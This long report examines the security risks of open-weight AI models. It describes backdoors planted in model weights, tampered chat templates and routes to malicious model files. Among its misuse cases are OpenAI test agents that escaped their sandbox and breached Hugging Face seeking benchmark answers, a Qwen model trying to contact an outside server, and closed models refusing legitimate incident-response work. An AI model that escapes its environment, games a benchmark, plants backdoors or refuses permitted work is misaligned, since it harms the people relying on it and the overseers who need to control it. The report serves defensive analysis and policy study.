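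High scores can also come from memorization. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities in open-source code, the model relied partly on memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. This didn't break the test's rules, but the model might do much worse on a bank's private software, which isn't in any model's training data.

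Underestimates of a model's danger are harder to rule out. When a model fails, the evaluator may have used poor tools or stopped too early, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying for years as tools improve. Zhang cites two statements from February 2026 about the limits of testing. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction.

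Zhang also argues that a test result means little unless the evaluator says who the attacker is. Zhang describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI described its attacker as skilled and well funded, although in biology it set out to judge the danger of a model helping novices. These are compatible, because one skilled group could alter an open model and publish it for everyone else. But OpenAI's tests didn't cover whether a novice could then succeed with the altered model.

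### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers would need to solve to manage these risks. They sort the problems into five groups that follow a model from its training data to its use. The lead authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, which may be one reason the list starts with training data.

Researchers want to know which kinds of harm filtering training data can prevent, whether it can work across many languages, images and much larger models, and whether a model can gain a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless. Progress is slow because a team may not learn that its filter failed until the end of an expensive training run, and then has to start again.

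Casper and colleagues' second group covers training methods that make a finished model harder to alter. They don't expect any such method to be unbreakable, since fine-tuning for long enough on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make tampering so slow and expensive that fewer people manage it.

The third group concerns tests like OpenAI's, in which evaluators alter the weights as an attacker might before the model is released. Testing only the original model can miss most of what an attacker would do, but evaluators cannot try every possible alteration.

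Staged deployment, the fourth group, means giving people partial access before publishing the weights, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Many developers already sell a model through their own service for days or months before they release the weights. That interval could be a safety test if they used it to look for misuse and were willing to cancel the release.

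The last group is about tracing models after release. People alter an open model, combine it with others and republish it, often in another country, until it is hard to tell where a copy came from or who is responsible for what it does. Better tracing could help investigators identify which model someone used and help companies check what they had downloaded, though it wouldn't make it possible to recall a dangerous model.

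## Tampered models and the risk to those who run them

Companies have their own reason to want better tracing, because a tampered copy of a model can harm the organisation that runs it. That organisation may only have downloaded a file from the wrong place, whereas misuse involves someone knowingly turning a model against other people. The file may contain ordinary malware, or the model's weights may contain a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears.

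### How a model reaches a company

Suppose Alder Mutual, the hypothetical insurer, wants to run one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba publishes the weights on Hugging Face. A volunteer compresses them to fit a cheaper graphics chip and uploads the result, and someone else merges the model with a version fine-tuned on insurance documents. Alder's engineers download the most convenient copy and connect it to an agent that can read files and run commands. Somebody could tamper with the model at any of these steps.

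Alibaba controls the training, and Alder can't check it. Researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, pointed out that customers have no guarantee against interference with the training, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

Anyone who re-uploads a model can change its files, including the programs that load it. In May 2026 Hugging Face users found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. Windows users who followed its instructions ran a program that stole data from their browsers and cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The fake topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that number to make the repository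 look trustworthy. The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar program, including some named after Qwen and DeepSeek models.

The malware in this attack arrived through a script that users ran to start the model, not through the weights. But weight files can also be dangerous to open, because developers have often distributed them in Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file.

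Compressed copies usually include a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into the format the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes work with Fujitsu Research of Europe on 18 models. A tampered template added hidden instructions to the prompt whenever the user typed certain phrases. A company that checked only the weights would miss such a change.

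People who download altered weights on purpose most often want a model that no longer refuses requests, according to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. They are trusting that whoever removed the refusals didn't add anything.

An attacker who breaks into a company's storage or an engineer's account can also alter a model after the company has downloaded it. Hugging Face is another obvious target, and OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, according to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*.

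### Backdoors that researchers planted in 2026

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. The researchers ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered a much larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They changed 32.8 million of its 176 billion parameters (0.019%), all in a component that looks up stored information while the model works. Their trigger was meant to switch off the model's refusals. They made one altered version for each of two public sets of harmful requests and counted how often each model gave real help.

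| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered models were as safe as the original. One of them got 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions right, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. A customer trying it out would have had no reason to suspect it. The backdoor failed about half the time, but an attacker who knew the trigger could ask a company's chatbot again. A different trigger worked 67% of the time on HarmBench, so the result didn't depend on one particular trigger.

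Microsoft researchers made an even smaller change, altering fewer than 10 rarely active neurons (small units of the network), according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The model passed standard safety evaluations, but an agent using it would run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

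Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, planted a backdoor in a model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The backdoor made the model write code that would let attackers run commands on a victim's computer. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

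These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how common backdoored models are. Fogel and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate this. They also assumed the victim had already accepted the altered file. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise the danger but doesn't make their results less valid.

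### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

Evaluators usually send a model many prompts and judge its answers. A backdoored model can answer all of them normally unless one contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. An evaluator who tried a thousand every second would need more than six years to try them all, and a real trigger could be longer.

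The trigger can also be the code a model is given, rather than a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repaired security flaws correctly in every software project but added one harmless extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style. An evaluator who tested them only on other projects would have seen only correct repairs.

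Someone who has the weights can look for signs of tampering inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to corrupt them, including the trigger, so the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests how the model responds to each. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's internal attention and make its output much less random. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a predictable output and may miss more complex backdoors, according to Xakep's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026). The scanner would probably struggle with the Linux example, which has no trigger phrase to recover.

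Advanced AI agents can also find suspicious changes when asked to inspect a model's weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, so a company needs to know which model it is supposed to have.

### Checking the origin before the behaviour

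Microsoft and NVIDIA built their joint guidance for companies around this point. Scovetta announced the guidance on October 16 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). The two companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to confirm where a file came from before testing what the model does.

The simplest check uses a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the code, so Alder could calculate the checksum of its copy and compare it with the one Alibaba published. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends that the university's staff do this and also check that the publisher is real and has a traceable history. The second check matters because an impostor can publish a correct checksum for a malicious file.

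A cryptographic signature gives better protection. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. NVIDIA signs the weights together with the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Fogel and colleagues built a similar check for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that accepted the original model and rejected their altered version.

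Signatures don't protect a company if the publisher is dishonest or if someone corrupted the model before it was signed. They are also less useful for modified copies. Compression changes the file, so even an untampered compressed copy won't match Alibaba's checksum or signature. Alder would be safer downloading the original and compressing it itself. For fine-tuned models, Microsoft recommends comparing the weights with those of the declared base model, because normal fine-tuning makes changes throughout the network, while implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. That comparison would presumably reveal less about a backdoor like Paxton-Fear's, because it came from training.

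When a model has no signature, the guidance tells companies to record its integrity as an open risk. Even a verified model needs controls that the provider of a closed model would often supply, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and use, and human oversight. Companies can update these controls much faster than anyone can retrain a model. The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company hosting its own model may also have no supplier to compensate it if the output is harmful or infringes someone's rights.

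The most useful controls limit what a model can do if all the checks fail. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their internet traffic and requiring human approval for risky commands. For example, a model with ProjectDiscovery's backdoor couldn't leak credentials it had no access to.

In December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and others to test models and reduce their risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The tools should make it easier to compare ordinary weaknesses between models, but such behavioural tests can't establish that a model file is genuine.

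### What self-hosting a Chinese model solves

Companies that avoid Chinese services and use only the weights remove one important risk, that their data will go to China. South Korea temporarily pulled the DeepSeek app from its app stores over allegations that the app had sent users' data to China without consent, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Unlike the app, the weights by themselves are only numbers and can't send data anywhere.

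An agent, however, can. Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that companies that feel safe because they host a model locally are wrong to treat the network as the threat, since the agent holds the tools. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, reported an apparent example. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

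Outside researchers thought training was a more likely explanation than espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model in a follow-up test by giving it the beginning of a network command to complete. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, and published its records. It said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

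The behaviour was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of actions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* separate trials is:

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a tampered model attempted something harmful in one of every 100,000 actions, a company that tested it on 10,000 actions would have less than a 10% chance of noticing. A service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. An accidental upload of a confidential file would do much the same damage as a deliberate one, and blocking unapproved internet traffic would stop both.

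Other problems are in the weights and persist wherever the model runs. The security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1 and found that details irrelevant to a programming task could raise the likelihood of severely insecure code by up to 50%, according to Zentera, another security vendor. This is a correlation and doesn't show that DeepSeek intended it. Similarly, a model trained to repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan will tend to do so on any server, although the filters on the developer's own app aren't included with the weights.

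| Risk | Using the Chinese developer's service | Running the weights oneself |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can read the prompts | Yes | No, unless an agent sends them out |
| The developer can change the model without warning | Yes | No |
| Insecure code or slanted answers learned in training | Yes | Yes |
| A backdoor from the developer | Yes | Yes |
| A backdoor from someone who re-uploaded the model | No | Yes, if the company doesn't check the file |

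None of these tests established that a Chinese developer had planted a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery and Fogel's team added the backdoors to Qwen models themselves, and could presumably have done the same to an American model. The technology company Cisco tested how well eight open-weight models resisted manipulation and described them as profoundly susceptible. The models came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and three Chinese developers. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message.

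A model's country of origin still matters for risks that a customer can't check, since a government might be able to pressure a developer under its control. It is a poor guide to other risks. An official Qwen release with a valid signature may well be safer to run than an anonymous copy of Llama.

### What customers of closed models can't check

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see, Cybernews reported.

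Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't check them with Microsoft's scanner or compare them with an earlier version. If a dishonest employee corrupted the model, customers would depend on the developer to notice and tell them. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that American law can require a provider to disclose the data customers send it, wherever its servers are. A European hospital that avoids DeepSeek's service because of Chinese law might therefore also hesitate to use OpenAI's.

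The advantage of inspection is limited, because nobody can read billions of weights and work out everything a model will do. Having the weights helps most in detecting changes someone made after release. Customers who go directly to a closed developer mostly avoid that danger because they don't download copies from strangers. Users of both open and closed models have to trust the original developer.

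## Recorded misuse and defence

People have used both closed and open-weight models to break into computers, deceive strangers and spy on citizens. Most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve closed models, largely because a developer that runs its own model can see what people ask it to do. When attackers run a model themselves, outsiders usually learn which one they used only by luck.

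Anthropic reported many of the known cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic (2025) describes an extortion campaign. Victims and security researchers reported other cases. The table lists the main cases in which the kind of model is known or strongly implied.

| When | Who | Model | Harm | How it came to light |
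|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported August 2025 | An extortionist | Claude (closed) | Data theft and ransom demands | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Late 2025 or 2026 | A lone hacker | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | Break-ins at 14 or more companies | The hacker's own files |
| Disrupted by August 2026 | Suspected Russian spies | Claude (closed) | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations | Anthropic's monitoring |
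| Spring 2026 | A French-speaking activist | Claude (closed), through stolen keys | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations, many of them political | Anthropic's monitoring |
| April 2026 | A Chinese app studio | Claude (closed) and other developers' models | Fake daters who talked to at least 25,000 people | Anthropic's monitoring |
| May 2026 | Virologists using a reseller | Claude (closed), then more permissive models | No known attack | Anthropic's filters |
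| July 2026 | OpenAI's own test agents | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (closed) | Breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring |
| Disrupted by August 2026 | A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Claude to build the system, local models to run it | Surveillance of about 25 million SIM cards | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Reported November 2026 | An unnamed attacker | Apparently an older open model | Break-in at a healthcare organisation in Argentina | A security company |

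### What Anthropic could do about biology

When Anthropic finds an operation like these, it can ban the accounts, adjust its filters and warn the authorities. After the 2025 extortion campaign, it also built a classifier to screen requests for similar activity. The five biology cases it disclosed in September 2026 are the best evidence of how well such measures work.

In May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take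 down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told governments and other AI laboratories what it had found.

The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The filters did more to slow a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models had given mostly clerical help. A developer could not have imposed that limit on someone running a downloaded model.

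In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Checking requests one at a time does not reveal whether an expert intends to make a painkiller or a poison.

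Anthropic doesn't say that any of these scientists meant harm, and it describes no attack. Its search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that state-supported scientists want the best American models and will evade controls to get them, but much weaker evidence that AI has brought a biological weapon closer. Anthropic concludes that developers should check who their users are and keep some record of what they do, which only a company that controls access to its model can do.

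### Fraud and fake images

The dating-app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Users paid to keep talking to them. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to convince doubtful users on video calls.

Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. In a single conversation, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary roleplay app, but Anthropic could recognise the fraud by looking across many accounts and conversations. An open model could presumably have played the same characters, since many people already use open models for roleplay, but nobody outside the studio would have had those records.

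The studio also used a small language model from another developer to suggest replies for the hired workers to send, and an image model to make profile pictures. Some of the worst harm from open weights has come from image models. Offenders have used downloadable image generators to produce child sexual abuse imagery on their own computers, where no service can block the request. Those cases show what can happen when anyone can alter a model in private, but they aren't evidence of misuse of open-weight language models.

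### Cases in which someone ran the model locally

Mali's surveillance platform is the clearest example of the limits of banning a user. A consultant used Claude to write software that collects calls, texts and location records from all three national mobile networks. The software could produce an intelligence file on any phone number and did not require users to provide a court order, though Malian law requires one for some records. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work, but the ban did not stop the surveillance because the finished platform ran local models on the intelligence service's own premises.

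Anthropic doesn't name the local models, but they were almost certainly open-weight, since a consultant could install them on a government's own machines. A Chinese defence researcher likewise ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. In both cases, Anthropic learned about the self-hosted models because the same people also used Claude.

CrowdStrike, which also tracks attackers, has seen open models used in break-ins. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November 2026 that dozens of groups were letting AI agents make more of their decisions, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Older models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards Loui called easy to overcome, were enough for many of them. If the model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again.

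Loui's example was the attack on the Argentine healthcare organisation. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. CyberScoop's account implies that the model was open but doesn't name it.

This goes somewhat further than Lawfare, which judged that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, though experts were using such models to work faster. The two accounts are compatible, because finding a common type of flaw in one website is much less than running a whole campaign, and Loui gave much of the credit to the harness.

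### What Britain's cyber agency reported

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers used programs that security testers had built to let AI agents probe systems for weaknesses. They combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to other companies' models. Victims suffered anything from outages to the takeover of their systems.

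The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were familiar and said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, compared with human attackers, the programs worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. Their activity was also conspicuous and easy for defenders to spot, though the agency warned that stealthier versions might follow. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) similarly forecasts that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

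Faster and cheaper attacks can still do much more damage. A forgotten password or unprotected server may have been safe for years because nobody had time to look for it, but an agent can find it in minutes. Some attacks in 2026 also went beyond known weaknesses. The French-speaking activist used Claude, a closed model, to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against at least four sites. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha also used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product.

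The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so its report doesn't establish that open weights caused the rise. Resellers often supply closed models through fake accounts or stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. Buyers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and also stole the customers' Claude logins.

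Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that attackers could also buy jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services on underground markets. If open models disappeared, many attackers would probably turn to these sellers. But an attacker can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely, while a developer can cancel a stolen key or a fake account.

### The breach of Hugging Face

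The best-documented AI attack of 2026 came from an OpenAI test in July, not from a criminal. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it applies to customers' requests, according to OpenAI (2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages.

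The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material from the benchmark, and broke into its production systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believed that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions.

The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents read some technical records of search queries and five datasets that seemed to be connected to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no other customer content affected.

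Hugging Face knew none of this when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real threats from daily noise, raised the alarm. Its staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 logged events quickly, and they first gave the attackers' commands to closed models. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

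Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, decipher commands the agents had encrypted, and identify which passwords and keys they had accessed. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

GLM-5.2 had refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. This worried evaluators, but it was also part of the reason the model was useful to Hugging Face. An attacker could have used the model just as freely. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

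The episode is strong evidence that an open model can help in an emergency, though Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to use one because it has the hardware and employs experts in running models. Many companies couldn't set up GLM-5.2 quickly enough during an attack. The developer of a closed model can also approve defenders in advance and relax its filters for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach, but using OpenAI's models would still have meant sending the logs outside Hugging Face's own machines.

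The breach also shows that keeping weights closed doesn't protect outsiders from a developer's own mistakes. OpenAI could monitor its agents, but it was slow to understand what they had done. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, when it asked for help cancelling some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

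### Why counting cases can't settle the argument

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency figures. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so only a few of those accounts may have belonged to dangerous people. Z.ai can't produce a comparable figure for people who run GLM on their own computers.

The number of recorded cases depends on how much misuse there is and how likely anyone is to discover it:

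recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone discovers the case and identifies the model

Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 3,000 with self-hosted ones. If developers detect and publish 10% of the closed-model attacks, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the self-hosted ones, the record will contain 100 closed-model cases and 30 self-hosted ones. Closed models will appear in the record more than three times as often, even though attackers used them a third as often.

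Investigators can seldom identify the model from a victim's logs. Hugging Face recorded thousands of the agents' actions and still couldn't tell at first whether a jailbroken closed model or an open one had produced them. The lone hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became known because OALABS, a security research group, obtained a copy of the working files from a compromised computer used to launch the attacks. Such files can also reveal self-hosted models, but investigators can't count on obtaining them.

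Attackers who want to avoid notice have a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Anthropic also publishes its most notable cases, so they are a poor sample even of the misuse it sees.

Detecting misuse depends more on who runs the model and what records they keep than on whether its weights are public. An inference provider can log requests to an open model and ban a customer, while misuse of a closed model can leave few useful traces. The virologists' platform relied on a service that didn't retain their requests. People who used stolen keys left records that pointed to the keys' owners, and the French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month.

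The shorter list of open-model cases is therefore poor evidence that open models are safe or that closed models are more dangerous. The gaps in the record also don't prove that there is a large amount of hidden misuse. Reports from victims avoid part of this problem because they include attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. The rise that the NCSC saw is evidence of this kind, and it suggests that AI-assisted attacks increased in late 2026. Investigators would have to identify the model used in a large, representative sample of attacks to estimate how much of that rise involved open models and how much involved closed ones.

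## The arguments over release and the policies they produced

The record of misuse is too incomplete to settle whether developers should publish the weights of their strongest models, so people have argued from what they expect to happen. The argument became political in July 2026, when American officials discussed banning Chinese open-weight models and more than 200 companies objected. Members of Congress then proposed several laws on advanced AI. None had passed by early December, while the European Union already had such a law.

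### Risk compared with what

Many defenders of open models base their case on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. If a search engine or an older model gives an attacker the same help, restricting the new model would give up its benefits without making anyone safer.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a six-step test. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and lists existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, judges how easily people could defend against the increase, and states what remains uncertain. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had skipped some steps, so the research couldn't show how much risk open models added. When they tried the test themselves,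 they found that open image models had already made fake sexual pictures of real people a considerably worse problem, but that open language models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws.

That judgment about software was reasonable in early 2024 but is out of date. Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 has since come close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building attacks on a browser. Evaluators have also begun to make the missing comparisons, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

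A hypothetical developer might apply the test before publishing a model that can find flaws in small companies' websites. The threat is an unskilled criminal breaking in. With free scanning tools, such people succeed in 200 of every 10,000 attempts, and the main defence is that hosting companies repair known flaws. In a trial, novices using the new model succeed in 240 of every 10,000 attempts, so the release adds 40 break-ins per 10,000, an increase of 20%. The developer decides that faster repairs could offset the increase, and publishes the model.

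The next developer starts from 240. If each new model adds another 20%, five releases look like this:

| Release | Break-ins per 10,000 attempts | Added by this release | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | | |
| First | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 288 | 48 | 88 |
| Third | 346 | 58 | 146 |
| Fourth | 415 | 69 | 215 |
| Fifth | 498 | 83 | 298 |

Every developer passed the same test, yet attackers now succeed two and a half times as often, and after ten releases they would succeed about six times as often. A fixed ceiling of 400 would have stopped the fourth release, though its developer could fairly object that the model added little more than the third had.

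Better defences can stop the total from growing. If hosting companies cut the success rate by a fifth between releases, each round multiplies the total by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so it slowly falls. Assessors therefore have to keep checking whether defenders made the improvements assumed in earlier assessments.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Critics of open release conclude that a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before it publishes a model's weights than before it sells access to the model, because nobody can recall published weights and testing before release may miss a danger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot undo a release.

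This is an argument for waiting, and its strength depends on how likely the developer's tests are to find a danger during the delay. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth $30 million a month, and that there is a 5% chance of a hidden danger that would eventually do $4 billion of damage, for an expected damage of $200 million. If three more months of testing would catch the danger 60% of the time, the delay prevents $120 million of expected damage and costs $90 million in lost benefits. If the tests would catch it only 30% of the time, the delay prevents $60 million of expected damage, which is less than it costs.

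Irreversibility also doesn't make a model dangerous. GPT-2 can't be recalled either, but there is no need to recall it. Permanence is part of what attracts customers, and developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had reason to value it. The argument is strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, because a mistaken release can't be corrected and there is no earlier open model to learn from.

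### The letter of July 2026

After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, officials in Washington discussed sanctions on Chinese developers, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* attributes these details to the New York Times. On July 24, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported.

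Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter and counted 235 signatories by August 2. They included the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon and Google, and the model developers Meta and Mistral. OpenAI signed late. Coinbase, Uber, Pinterest and Cognition, which build on open models, also signed, as did the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

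Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let companies use cheap models for ordinary work. The signatories say the resulting competition lowers prices and that customers avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They also want it to avoid premature restrictions and to distinguish unlawful copying of closed models from distillation in general.

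The signatories never mention China, although the officials' discussions were about Chinese models. They also don't commit to publishing any of their own weights, so OpenAI and Google could sign without changing how they sell their best models.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of similar ability to detect and respond to them. They also argue that more of a model's flaws will be found and fixed if many researchers have access to it. They conclude that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July breach is a good example of how openness can help defenders.

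Amodei answered within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

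Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly a defence can spread. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in days, though many owners will be slow to install it. Vaccinating a population takes much longer. The signatories' case is therefore much stronger for software than for biology, and nearly all their security examples are about software.

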